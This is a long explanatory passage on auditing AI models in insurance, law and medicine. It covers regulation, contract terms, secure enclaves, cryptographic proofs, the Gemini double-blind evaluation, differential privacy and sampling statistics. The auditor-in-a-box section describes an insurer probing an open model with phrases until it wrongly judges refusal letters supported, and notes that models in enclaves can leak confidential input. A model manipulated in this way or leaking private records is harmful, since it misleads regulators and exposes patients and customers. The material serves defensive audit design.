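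The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported that the agency confirmed the subpoenas in October 2026. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that each company received 50 pages of demands covering security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials. The marketing materials are the most relevant here because vendors publish accuracy figures in them. In 2024 the FTC accused DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", of never having tested whether its output matched a human lawyer's. The FTC can demand a vendor's evidence for such a claim, but the vendor may have no client outcomes to provide. The agency also has limited authority over insurers and non-profit hospitals.

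The EU's AI Act imposes duties on "high-risk" AI, and it covers the three domains unevenly:

| Domain | High-risk under the EU AI Act? | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance | Yes for assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. No for a warehouse. | 2 December 2027 |
| Law | No for a law firm sorting emails. The list covers AI that helps courts research and apply the law. | 2 December 2027, for the courts' AI |
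| Medicine | Yes for emergency patient triage, which is on the list. A sepsis warning would probably qualify separately, as a medical device that needs outside certification. | 2 December 2027 for triage, 2 August 2028 for devices |

The duties for listed uses were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendment, in force since July 2026, postponed them. Even when they apply, life and health insurers' models will not need an outside audit, because the Act lets their providers assess their own compliance. The Act also generally requires a high-risk system's logs to be kept for at least six months. If labels take eighteen months, a client that kept its logs only for the minimum would delete them a year before anyone could check whether the decisions were correct.

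### Access to the vendor

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for audits of companies that develop the most capable models. At higher levels, the auditor has more access and relies less on the company's word.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can examine | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of the model, selected internal documents, key staff | $300,000–$600,000 |
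| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, samples of training and testing logs, past incidents, staff from several departments | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All models and training data, and any decision or process | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | All of the above, plus the hardware, with surprise inspections and several independent teams | Several million dollars a year |

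At level 1 the auditor takes most of the company's statements at face value. At level 2 the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests, which can reveal selective reporting of good results but would probably miss a long-running deception. Level 3 should expose most concealment, and level 4 is meant to detect even a well-funded attempt to cheat. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered only level 1 achievable immediately. They expected level 2 by mid-2026 and thought levels 3 and 4 might be possible during 2027 if companies and funders invested heavily.

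These levels concern access to developers, not to clients' outcomes. An auditor with level 4 access to a vendor could inspect every training run and still not know whether the warehouse burned down or the patient had sepsis. A client's records, in turn, cannot show how the vendor trained the model. Level 2 does include checking that the model under test is the one in use, which a client's auditor badly needs to know. One audit of the vendor could serve many clients, so it would be wasteful for every hospital to pay for its own. Each client would still need its own study of outcomes, given how much the first Epic model's results varied between hospitals.

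### What the contract should contain

Regulators rarely require this kind of audit, so the auditor's rights come mostly from contracts. The best time for a client to obtain the vendor's cooperation is before buying the model, because the client has less to bargain with once it has built its work around the model. According to NAIC minutes, Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, which rates insurers' financial strength, told state regulators in August 2026 that testing rights and notice of important updates can be much harder to obtain than other safeguards.

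The access clause should list the records and model versions the auditor may examine, the people the auditor may interview, and how long this access lasts. It should require the client to keep its logs until the last label arrives, and the vendor to announce model changes and keep old versions available for testing. Otherwise the vendor may have withdrawn the model by the time the auditor finds a puzzling error. The clause also has to bind the vendor, because its standard terms may forbid outsiders from testing the product or publishing results.

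Sampling rights let the auditor choose which cases to inspect. If the client chooses them, it can leave out embarrassing ones without falsifying any records. The auditor should be able to draw from the whole log, including decisions that an employee overruled, and to ask for more cases if the first batch raises doubts. If a case is too sensitive to show, the client should have to list it as withheld and give a reason, so that the auditor can count the withheld cases.

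The contract should set a deadline for delivering labels, because without one a client can postpone bad news indefinitely by describing difficult cases as still under review. Suppose an insurer's model makes its decisions in January 2027 and the parties agree to judge them by claims over eighteen months. The contract could require the insurer to deliver every label by the end of August 2028, marking any claim still open as unresolved. It should also state what happens if the insurer misses the date. A sensible rule is for the auditor to report how many labels are missing and how far they could change the result.

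Freedom to report means that neither the client nor the vendor can suppress the result. Brundage and colleagues would let companies correct factual errors and would keep sensitive details out of the public version, but would not let anyone influence the conclusions. A contract could give each side 30 days to respond, then let the auditor publish the error rate, its margin of uncertainty and the method, whatever the result. For a law firm, lawyers would have to approve that list before the work started. If the client insists on a veto, the auditor should at least be free to disclose it.

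The client or vendor will usually pay the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please them. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that checked their pollution. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. The results, published in 2013, showed that these auditors were 80% less likely than those working under the usual system to pass a factory that broke the limit. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment doesn't show how much the source of the money mattered by itself.

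An AI audit can copy much of this. The client and vendor can put a fixed fee in escrow before the work starts, a regulator or trade body can choose the auditor, and a second auditor can recheck a few cases. Brundage and colleagues also call for auditors to disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving between audit work and the industry. They set stricter payment rules at levels 3 and 4, and at level 3 they would require someone other than the audited company to pay. That may be unrealistic for a single hospital, but a fee that doesn't depend on the result costs nothing extra.

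## Running the test without exposing the client's data or the vendor's model

A contract can give the auditor a right to the result even if the client won't show its files and the vendor won't show its model. Suppose a hospital has 500 patient charts, each with an agreed label for whether the patient had sepsis, and a vendor has a model that reads a chart and answers yes or no. To calculate the model's accuracy, somebody has to bring the charts, the labels and the model together.

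The simplest way is for the hospital to send the charts through its ordinary account with the vendor and mark the answers itself. This costs almost nothing and keeps the model private, and under a zero-data-retention contract the vendor promises to delete the charts. But the auditor has to trust the hospital's score, and the hospital has to trust the vendor to keep its promise. A vendor that kept the charts could train its next version on them, which would raise the score without making the model any better at new patients. Test material can also leak by accident. *TRUCE* (Rajore, Chandran and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that researchers exposed 4.7 million test questions to OpenAI's models by testing them under terms that did not rule out reuse.

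Four designs replace some of these promises with technical controls.

| Design | Where the calculation happens | Whom the others must trust | Extra cost for a large model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated evaluation | On the client's computers | The client, not to copy the model or change the score | Hardware and staff at every site |
| Secure enclave | In a sealed area of a processor, often in a cloud | The chip makers, and whoever checked the software | About 1–3% if well configured, 30–40% if not |
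| Secure multi-party computation | On both sides' computers, using scrambled numbers | Nobody with the data, but fast versions assume that both sides follow the rules | Hundreds of times the computing time, plus heavy data traffic |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Usually on the vendor's computers | The vendor, with the charts but not with the arithmetic | Roughly 40 to 95 times the computing time |

### Sending the model to the records

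In federated evaluation, the vendor sends a copy of the model to each client, which runs it on its own records and shares only the scores. MedPerf, a medical AI testing platform from the industry group MLCommons, works this way. A committee defines the task, the data format and the formula for the score. The model's owner packs the model into a container, a software package that runs the same way on any computer. Each hospital converts its records to the agreed format, runs the container behind its own firewall, looks at the result and decides whether to upload it. In a competition to outline brain tumours in scans, the organisers used MedPerf to run 41 models at 32 sites on six continents.

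The four health systems that tested Epic's second sepsis model had a similar arrangement. One advantage is that every site gets its own score, which matters when results vary between hospitals as much as they did for Epic's first model.

The container might send records out, but the hospital can prevent this by disconnecting the computer from the internet during the test. The vendor has to trust the hospital not to copy the model. The auditor has to trust the hospital even more, because a hospital that dislikes a score can decline to upload it, repeat the test on easier patients or type in a different number. To make such cheating harder, the auditor can watch the run, hash the answers as soon as it finishes, and re-mark some of them on site.

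Large models make the design expensive. A model with 400 billion weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets, fills about 200 gigabytes even when compressed to four bits per weight, which is more than two of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 chips can hold. Vendors of the most capable models also refuse to hand over the weights, because anyone who has them has the product. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no outside evaluator who has received an unprotected copy of such a model in order to keep a test secret. Plain federated evaluation therefore suits small specialised models and those whose weights are already public. For other models, MLCommons has begun to combine MedPerf with secure enclaves, which let a model run on someone else's computer without the computer's owner being able to read the model.

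### Sealing the model and the charts in an enclave

A secure enclave is a hardware-isolated area of a processor. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, using a key that it creates when the enclave starts and destroys when the enclave stops. The machine's operator can switch the machine off but cannot read the enclave's contents. The hospital can therefore send in its charts, the vendor can send in its model, and only the score comes out.

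Both sides need to know what software is running inside, because a program in the enclave could simply send the charts to the vendor. They find out through attestation, a signed statement from the hardware of exactly which software the enclave is running. The process works as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes a certificate that lets anyone recognise the chip's signature.
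2. As the enclave starts, the chip takes a hash of each layer of software, from the operating system to the program that runs the test.
3. The hospital sends the enclave a new random number. The chip signs this number together with the hashes, so the hospital knows that the statement is not a copy of an old one.
4. The hospital compares the hashes with those of the software it has approved. To get the approved hashes, the hospital or somebody it trusts builds the software from its published source code.
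5. If everything matches, the hospital encrypts the charts so that only this enclave can open them, and sends them in. The vendor makes the same checks before sending its model.
6. The enclave runs the model, marks the answers against the labels, releases the score and shuts down.

The hospital and vendor still have to trust the chip manufacturers, because every signature depends on their keys. Trask and colleagues explain that a cloud company would normally need the manufacturer's help to read an enclave or fake its attestation. If the manufacturer's keys leak, the protection fails for everyone.

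A vendor could still submit a better model for testing than the one it sells. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a public log. After a test, the enclave publishes a signed entry containing the score and the hashes of the model and the test. If the vendor later serves the model from an enclave too, a client can check that the model answering its questions has the hash recorded in the log. The prototype was slow because it ran on Amazon enclaves without a GPU, the kind of chip that normally runs AI models. Processing 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) cost $5.80, against $0.12 on an ordinary GPU.

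GPUs with built-in protection have removed most of that slowdown. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same models on the same machine with the protection on and off. The protection slowed the machine by about 1–3% with well-configured software and by 30–40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, which sells this technology. They did not test whether the protection works, or include the time needed to start an enclave and check its attestation.

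Their explanation for the range is convincing, though. The GPU does its arithmetic at full speed, but the system has to encrypt every command the main processor sends it, which adds about 12 microseconds each time. Well-configured software reduces the total delay by bundling the many small commands that standard software sends separately. The higher losses also appeared when models read long inputs and gave short answers, so an auditor whose model reads a forty-page chart and answers yes or no should budget for the higher figure. Even then, the computing for 500 charts would cost little compared with paying the experts who labelled them.

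Mistakes in the setup are a bigger worry than speed. Before WhatsApp launched an enclave system that lets AI summarise users' encrypted messages, the security firm Trail of Bits found 28 flaws in it, eight of them high-severity. The firm's *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* describes several. The system loaded some of its settings after the chip had taken the hashes. An insider at Meta, WhatsApp's owner, could have used those settings to load a program that copied every message, and the attestation would still have looked valid. The system also left out the new random number in step 3, so an attacker who broke into one enclave could have reused its signed statement indefinitely.

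Meta fixed 16 of the flaws before launch, partly fixed four and left eight minor ones. The flaws Trail of Bits described were mistakes in how Meta built the system, and the security firm still thinks enclaves can protect private data. But Meta has far more security engineers than a hospital or a company that sells sepsis models, and it needed outsiders to find these problems. A client should treat an enclave that no outsider has examined as unproven.

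### The double-blind test of Gemini

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary model in the most capable class. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares the aim to keeping a student from seeing exam questions in advance. The model tested was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Gemini.

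Two organisations tested Gemini separately. AVERI, a non-profit institute for AI auditing, used safety questions from MLCommons' AILuminate test that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own questions, designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore. Neither could see Gemini's weights, and Google could not see the questions or the answers, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. OpenMined, a non-profit, wrote PySyft, the software that coordinated the tests. It had run a trial in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute, using an old public model and five public test questions.

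Trask and colleagues set out the procedure in seven steps. The model's owner and the evaluator first gather their material and agree to work together. One of them starts an enclave, and can switch it off but has no other advantage. Each then requests and checks the attestation. If their programs must fit together closely, they can exchange dummy versions of the model and the test. Next, each uploads its real material in encrypted form, along with its code, the secret parts of which it may black out. Each reviews the other's code, while a program confirms that the blacked-out parts use only approved functions that cannot send data anywhere, such as adding two tables of numbers. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the result to whoever they agreed should have it.

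AVERI's test ran in Google's cloud on one H100 GPU and an Intel processor, both with memory protection switched on. AVERI's staff decrypted the answers and graded them.

The published account, whose authors mostly work for organisations that took part, describes three gaps. Some of the code that runs Gemini relies on Google's proprietary functions, and replacing them would have taken too much engineering. AVERI therefore could not inspect all the code or confine it to approved functions, and it knowingly accepted this limitation. Outsiders also could not reproduce the enclave's operating system exactly, because Google's private signing keys go into each build, although Google publishes the source code and an outside party validates the build process. Finally, Google's own services signed and verified the attestation report.

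These gaps are more serious in combination because the evaluators wanted to hide their questions from Google, which supplied the model, some code that nobody else could read, the cloud and the cloud's attestation service. Nothing suggests that Google looked at the questions, but the arrangement protects an evaluator better against an accidental leak than against a vendor determined to cheat. A hospital could reduce this risk by running the enclave in a different company's cloud and having a third party verify the attestation.

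Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review, rather than extra computing, were the main bottleneck. Citing Nvidia, they put the computing overhead below 5%. They want to extend the method to models that need many GPUs. Asad and Grunseid had already run a 397-billion-parameter model on eight protected GPUs in one machine, but did not measure the overhead of linking several machines.

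AVERI's staff could freely read the answers in the Gemini test because the questions were not about real patients, but in a hospital audit, a model's answer may repeat what is in a patient's chart. The enclave can mark yes-or-no answers itself. Longer answers need either reviewers who are allowed to read the charts or a second model inside the enclave to mark them.

### An auditor in a box

An "auditor in a box" is an open model, one whose weights anyone can download, that runs inside an enclave and answers agreed questions about private logs. Suppose an insurer uses AI to refuse claims, and a regulator wants to know how often the refusal letter gives a reason that the claim file doesn't support. Together they write and sign a plan that specifies which logs go in, the exact wording of the question, and what comes out. The insurer encrypts its logs and sends them to the enclave. The model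 compares each letter with its file, and a simple program counts the answers and releases the total without the regulator ever reading a file.

The plan can restrict the output to a single yes or no, such as whether more than 5% of the letters failed. Each run then reveals at most one bit of information, however badly the model behaves. A thousand runs could still reveal a thousand bits, so the plan should also limit the number of runs.

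Longer answers are riskier because a model in an enclave can still reveal confidential parts of its input in its replies, as Duddu and He (2026) point out in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*. They trained a model to resist questions designed to extract such details and added a monitor that rewrites any reply containing them. Releasing only a count avoids most of this problem.

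The model will sometimes be wrong. If it flags a letter unfairly, the insurer can appeal by supplying the missing context, and the model then reassesses the letter with that context inside the enclave. A public record of failed appeals would expose an insurer that kept resubmitting until it got the answer it wanted. The auditor should also measure the model's sensitivity and specificity on letters with known answers, as for a human reviewer.

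Deliberate manipulation is harder to deal with. Both sides can trust an open model because both can examine it, but the insurer can also practise on its own copy. It could try thousands of phrases until one, placed in a refusal letter, made the model answer "supported". Keeping the model secret from the insurer would prevent this, but then the insurer would have to trust the auditor's choice of model. A possible compromise is to have several models from different auditors vote. Even then, an insurer that supplies its own logs can change them first, so the enclave should draw them directly from the insurer's systems where possible.

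The idea exists as a working prototype but not as an established service. Vendors could also use it to relax zero-data-retention contracts by keeping logs that only an agreed enclave program can decrypt. However, they would then hold logs that a security failure could expose.

### Calculating with numbers that neither side can read

Secure multi-party computation needs no special chip, so neither side has to trust a chip maker to keep its data secret. Each side splits its numbers into random-looking pieces and sends one piece of each to the other side. Suppose the hospital's number is 7 and the vendor's is 5. The hospital splits 7 into 31 and −24, keeps 31 and sends −24. The vendor splits 5 into −12 and 17, keeps −12 and sends 17. The hospital adds 31 and 17 to get 48, and the vendor adds −24 and −12 to get −36. Adding these totals gives 12, the correct sum, though neither side sent its own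 number. Real systems choose the pieces from a fixed range in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock, so a single piece reveals nothing about the original number.

Multiplication is harder because the two sides have to exchange messages and use up random numbers prepared in advance. A language model with seven billion parameters does roughly seven billion multiplications for every token it processes.

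Rajore and colleagues ran such a model, Llama 2, through the same test in three ways. Each item took 0.053 seconds without protection, 0.054 seconds in an enclave and 12.3 seconds by multi-party computation. At those speeds, the whole test of 5,153 items would take under five minutes without protection and almost 18 hours by multi-party computation. For multi-party computation, the two computers would also exchange 39 gigabytes per item, or about 199,000 gigabytes in total. Rajore and colleagues used a very fast connection between them. Over an ordinary one-gigabit link, moving the data alone would take more than five minutes per item.

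Their timing tests used inputs of only 100 tokens, while a hospital chart can run to many thousands. Newer systems are faster, but *FuseFSS* (2026) still tested only 128 tokens at a time. Duddu and He cite reports that running language models under cryptographic protection takes hundreds of seconds per token. The method is much more practical for small models. An image classifier in Rajore and colleagues' tests took a third of a second per picture, and an insurer's pricing formula with a few dozen inputs would need far less calculation.

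The fastest versions also assume that both sides run the agreed program correctly and cheat only by trying to learn from the messages they receive. Slower versions withstand a side that breaks the rules. In either case, the vendor must reveal the model's structure, though not its weights.

### Proving a score without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof shows that somebody did a calculation correctly without revealing the secret numbers in it. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies this to test scores in four steps. The vendor converts the model into a form suitable for proofs and publishes a hash of its weights, which commits the vendor to that exact model. The vendor then runs the model on the test cases as usual. For each answer, it makes a proof that the model with the published hash gives that answer to that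 input. Finally, it combines the proofs into a certificate that anyone can check.

If the vendor only bundles the proofs, readers can see every answer. The vendor can release the accuracy figure alone by adding a further proof over the whole bundle, but this takes more computing. A client who later suspects that the vendor has switched models can choose any live answer and demand a proof with the same hash.

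The proof hides the model from readers, but the vendor still sees the charts, because whoever makes the proof needs both the model and the inputs. In South and colleagues' design, the inputs are public. In the hospital's test, the vendor would read the charts, as it already does when the hospital uses the model, but publish only their hashes. The hospital would publish a hash of its labels before the test. The auditor could then check the score without seeing the charts or the model, and neither side could change its contribution afterwards without being detected.

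Until recently, proofs for large models were too slow to be useful. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, an earlier system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a seven-billion-parameter model. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) proved a run of 4,096 tokens through a 32-billion-parameter model in 92.5 seconds on one GPU, for 6.4 cents. At that rate, proving runs on 500 charts of that length would take about 13 hours and cost $32. But Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge, so each one reveals a little about the model. About 20,000 of them would give away the weights, so Solberg recommends the system only for open models.

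FlashProve, which Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced in November, hides the weights. Solberg reports that it proved runs of Llama 4, a model with 400 billion parameters, at about 111 tokens per second on one H100. By default, each proof covers only the token that follows a passage of 1,024 tokens. One token is enough for a yes or no, but 1,024 tokens is only a page or two of text, and many charts are longer. Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) puts the cost at 70 to 95 times that of a normal run.

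Both systems convert the model to whole-number arithmetic and prove the answers of the converted version. They do this because AI chips round numbers slightly differently depending on how they group the work, so the same input can produce different answers, which makes an exact proof of the original impossible. In Solberg's version of the 32-billion-parameter model, the most likely next token differed from the original's at 13.7% of positions in a sample of text, though the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models, fell only from 83.2% to 81.8%. The hospital wants to know the accuracy of the model it actually uses, and the proof would cover that model if the vendor gave its customers the whole-number version.

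*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) instead tries to prove the original model's answers by checking random parts of the calculation and allowing for rounding. That reduces the work but weakens the guarantee. At the default settings, a vendor could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Checking takes even less work if nobody needs to hide the input. With *Maverick* (2026), a laptop can use Llama 4 on a remote server and verify its work at 7 to 15 tokens per second, but in that mode the server's owner can read the charts.

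For a large model with secret weights, an enclave is currently the only one of the four designs that hides both the charts from the vendor and the model from the hospital at a reasonable price. Proofs are worth adding when the vendor already sees the data and the dispute is about which model the vendor ran.

### What a published score can leak

An accuracy score can reveal a patient's diagnosis. Suppose the model is right about 460 of the 500 patients, and the hospital publishes an accuracy of 92.0%. One patient then withdraws, and the hospital publishes a new figure for the remaining 499. If it is 92.2%, the model was wrong about that patient. If it is still 92.0%, the model was right. Anyone who knows who withdrew and what the model predicted can work out whether that person had sepsis. Scores for small groups can reveal even more. If the model flagged all 20 patients from one nursing home,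 a published accuracy of 100% for that group reveals that all 20 had sepsis.

The vendor can also work out the labels from exact scores. If it submits the same model twice with one answer changed, the score moves by 0.2 percentage points, and the direction shows which answer was right. About 500 such runs would recover every label in the test. The contract should therefore limit how many versions the vendor may submit.

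Differential privacy reduces these leaks by adding random noise to each published figure. The noise must be large enough that, for any two sets of records that differ in a single case, no result is more than e^ε times as likely with one set as with the other. Smaller values of the privacy parameter ε (epsilon) give more privacy. At ε = 1, e^ε is about 2.7, so seeing the score can change a reader's odds about any one case by at most a factor of 2.7.

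The noise usually comes from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and falls away equally on both sides. Its scale, a measure of how large the noise tends to be, is the most that one case can change the score, divided by ε. In a test with n cases, one case can change the accuracy by at most 1/n, which gives:

noise scale = 1 / (n × ε)

For the 500 charts with ε = 1, the noise has a scale of 1/500, or 0.2 percentage points. It stays within three times that, or 0.6 percentage points, about 95% of the time.

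| Published figure | Cases | ε for each figure | Noise scale | 95% of noise falls within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole test | 500 | 1 | 0.2 points | ±0.6 points |
| One score for a subgroup | 20 | 1 | 5 points | ±15 points |
| 20 scores for the whole test | 500 | 0.05 | 4 points each | ±12 points |

The noise hardly matters for a single score, because it is smaller than the uncertainty from testing only 500 patients, but it makes the subgroup figure almost useless. The 20 scores are noisier because each release about the same patients reveals a little more, and the values of ε add up. To keep the total at 1, the hospital can use only 0.05 for each release. If it used ε = 1 for every release, the total would be 20 and the factor would rise from 2.7 to about 485 million, which is no protection.

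The effect of the noise on each figure depends on how many cases that figure is based on. Missed cases matter more to a hospital than overall accuracy, as Epic's first model showed. At the rate in the Michigan study, 500 charts would include about 33 patients with sepsis. The noise on the share of missed cases would then have a scale of 3 percentage points, even if the hospital used its whole ε on that one figure. The parties should therefore decide before the test which few figures to publish. They should also count patients, not charts, because a patient with three charts can change the score three times as much as a patient with one.

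Whoever adds the noise could keep drawing new random numbers until the score looked good. To prevent this, the enclave should draw the noise once, as part of the program that both sides approved. An auditor who has signed a confidentiality agreement can still receive the exact score.

### Correct arithmetic on false labels

These designs can show which calculation ran, but not that the labels were true. Suppose the hospital relabels 20 of the model's 40 errors as correct answers before the test. The measured accuracy would rise from 92% to 96%, and this false figure would still come with a genuine enclave attestation and a valid zero-knowledge proof.

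If the auditor already holds hashes of the original charts and labels, the program in the enclave can check the files it receives against those hashes and withhold the score if any differ. Labels that were false from the start would pass this check, so the audit still needs blind re-review. The auditor also cannot tell from a signed score whether the hospital left out the patients who were hardest to diagnose.

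## Drawing a sample of decisions for expert review

An auditor can stop a hospital from leaving out its hardest patients by drawing the cases from the sealed log. Experts can rarely review the whole log. For example, reviewing 50,000 insurance decisions at fifteen minutes each would take 12,500 hours. Experts review a sample instead, and the auditor calculates how far the sample's error rate could be from that of the whole log.

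### Simple random samples

In a simple random sample, every decision has the same chance of selection. Suppose an insurer's model has made 50,000 decisions, the auditor draws 500, and the experts find 15 errors. The estimated error rate is 3%, but a different 500 would probably have given a slightly different figure. The standard error measures how much the estimate typically varies from sample to sample:

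standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

The standard error is √(p(1 − p) / n), where p is the error rate and n is the number of cases reviewed. Here it is √(0.03 × 0.97 / 500), or 0.76 percentage points. About 95% of samples give an estimate within two standard errors of the true rate, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 1.5% to 4.5%. Wilson's formula, which works better when errors are rare, gives 1.8% to 4.9%. Neither interval accounts for reviewers' mistakes, so the auditor still has to correct for them.

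The precision of the estimate depends on how many cases the experts review and hardly at all on how many the model decided. A sample of 500 from five million decisions would give about as precise an estimate as 500 from 50,000. Halving the standard error takes four times as many reviews.

Lawyers who search documents for lawsuits customarily sample 2,399 of them, which is enough to estimate any percentage to within 2 points at 95% confidence. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) calls this an "odd fixation". The 2-point margin applies in the worst case, when the true rate is 50%. At a true rate of 1%, the margin is about 0.4 points, which is still large compared with the rate.

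### When the experts find no errors

If the experts find nothing wrong in 500 cases, the formula gives a standard error of zero, as if the model were certainly perfect. A better question is how high the true error rate could be without making a clean sample surprising. If the rate is p, each case has a 1 − p chance of being correct, and all n cases are correct with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting that probability to 5% gives the upper bound:

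(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, after 500 reviews without an error, the auditor can state with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 0.6%. Drug-safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is, because it gives only an upper limit and the true rate may be far lower. The rule also assumes that the reviewers would have noticed an error, which is why *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked.

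Under the rule, supporting the rate that Pieces claimed, below 0.001%, would require reviewing 3 / 0.00001, or 300,000, summaries without finding one error. Pieces had enough summaries, since Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising* reports that it had produced more than 5.4 million. But at five minutes each, the reviews would take 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work for one physician. One real error would raise the requirement to about 474,000 reviews. If the physician wrongly flagged one correct summary in 10,000, the 300,000 reviews would also produce about 30 false errors.

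An auditor with a normal budget therefore cannot confirm such a claim by random sampling alone. A clean sample of 3,000 would support "below 0.1%", a much weaker claim that the vendor could defend.

### Reviewing more of the risky cases

Errors usually cluster, and an auditor who knows roughly where can get a more precise estimate from the same number of reviews. In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the decisions into groups, called strata, and draws a separate random sample from each. For an insurer, the auditor might group decisions by policy size, the model's stated confidence, or whether an employee changed the recommendation.

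Suppose 5% of decisions are high-risk and have an error rate of 10%, while the other 95% have an error rate of 0.5%. The overall error rate is then 0.975%. A simple random sample of 1,000 decisions would estimate that rate with a standard error of 0.31 percentage points, but it would include only about 50 high-risk decisions, too few to measure their error rate well.

The best division gives each group reviews in proportion to its share of the decisions multiplied by its standard deviation. For a yes-or-no verdict, the standard deviation is √(p × (1 − p)). The product is 0.05 × 0.300, or 0.015, for the high-risk group and 0.95 × 0.0705, or 0.067, for the ordinary group. The high-risk group should therefore get 0.015 / 0.082 of the reviews, or about 183 of the 1,000. This lowers the standard error to 0.26 points, and a simple random sample would take about 1,440 reviews to match it.

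| High-risk reviews | Ordinary reviews | Standard error of the overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 950 | 0.30 points |
| 183 | 817 | 0.26 points |
| 500 | 500 | 0.31 points |
| 800 | 200 | 0.48 points |

It is easy to review too many decisions from the high-risk group. The ordinary group contains almost half of all the errors, thinly spread, so an auditor who sends 800 reviews to the high-risk group will estimate the overall error rate less accurately than one who ignores the groups.

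The auditor cannot estimate the overall error rate by adding up the errors in such a sample, because high-risk cases make up a much larger share of the sample than of all decisions. Suppose the experts find 18 errors among the 183 high-risk cases and 4 among the 817 ordinary ones. The raw error rate would be 22 in 1,000, or 2.2%, more than twice the true rate.

To correct this, the auditor weights each case by the inverse of its chance of selection. If the log contains 2,500 high-risk decisions, each one reviewed had a 183 in 2,500 chance of selection and represents 13.7 decisions. Each reviewed case from the 47,500 ordinary decisions represents 58.1. The estimated number of errors is 18 × 13.7 + 4 × 58.1, or about 479, which is 0.96% of the 50,000 decisions. One more error in the ordinary group would raise the estimate by 0.12 percentage points, so the experts should double-check the ordinary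 cases.

The auditor has to guess each group's error rate before the review. A bad guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it, as long as every decision has some chance of being selected. *Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) describes software that improves the guesses as the review goes on. It predicts each group's error rate from the cases already reviewed and assigns more reviews where the uncertainty is greatest. It also reserves some reviews for a random selection from all the remaining decisions, in case the predictions are wrong.

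Their method can also prioritize errors with larger consequences. They tested it on wildlife records from Kenya, the kind that determine how much landowners earn for conserving nature. Mistaking cattle for a lion adds a rare species to the record, while confusing two common species may hardly matter. The submitted labels gave a diversity score of 8.16, which fell to 4.94 after experts corrected them. An insurer's auditor could similarly weight errors by money, so that a mispriced factory counts more than a mispriced garage.

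### Stretching expert labels with an AI judge

An AI judge can mark all 50,000 decisions for much less than experts would charge, but it makes mistakes of its own. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes the dilemma: a small set of expert labels gives an imprecise estimate, while the judge's labels alone give a biased one. Prediction-powered inference, which *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) traces to work from 2023, combines the two. The judge marks every case, experts mark a random sample, and the auditor uses the sample to correct the judge's average:

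estimate = judge's error rate on all cases + average of (expert's verdict − judge's verdict) on the reviewed cases

An error counts as 1 and a correct output as 0, so the expert's score minus the judge's is −1 when the judge wrongly flags a correct output, +1 when it misses an error, and 0 when the two agree.

Suppose the judge flags 4% of the 50,000 decisions. Its false flags make up 1.25% of all cases and its misses 0.25%, so a random 500 would contain about six false flags and one miss. The estimate is 4% − 1.25% + 0.25%, or 3.0%. Its standard error combines the variation in the judge's verdicts with the variation in the differences:

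√(0.0384 / 50,000 + 0.0149 / 500) = 0.55 points

Without the judge, the same 500 reviews gave a standard error of 0.76 points, and it would take about 950 reviews to reach 0.55. The judge reduces the number of reviews needed because a correction that is usually zero is easier to estimate than the error rate.

The gain disappears if the judge is slightly worse. Suppose it wrongly flags 2% of all cases and misses errors in another 1%, so it disagrees with the experts on 3%. The estimate is still 3.0%, but the standard error rises to 0.78 points, a little worse than with no judge at all. This judge agrees with the experts 97% of the time, but so would a judge that passed every output, because only 3% of the outputs are wrong. As a rough rule, this version of the method helps only if the judge disagrees with the experts less often than the model makes errors.

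A later version, PPI++, lets the auditor give the judge's verdicts less weight. Giving the second judge's verdicts about half weight would lower the standard error to 0.63 points. The auditor has to estimate the best weight from the same 500 cases, of which only about 15 contain errors, so the weight will be imprecise too.

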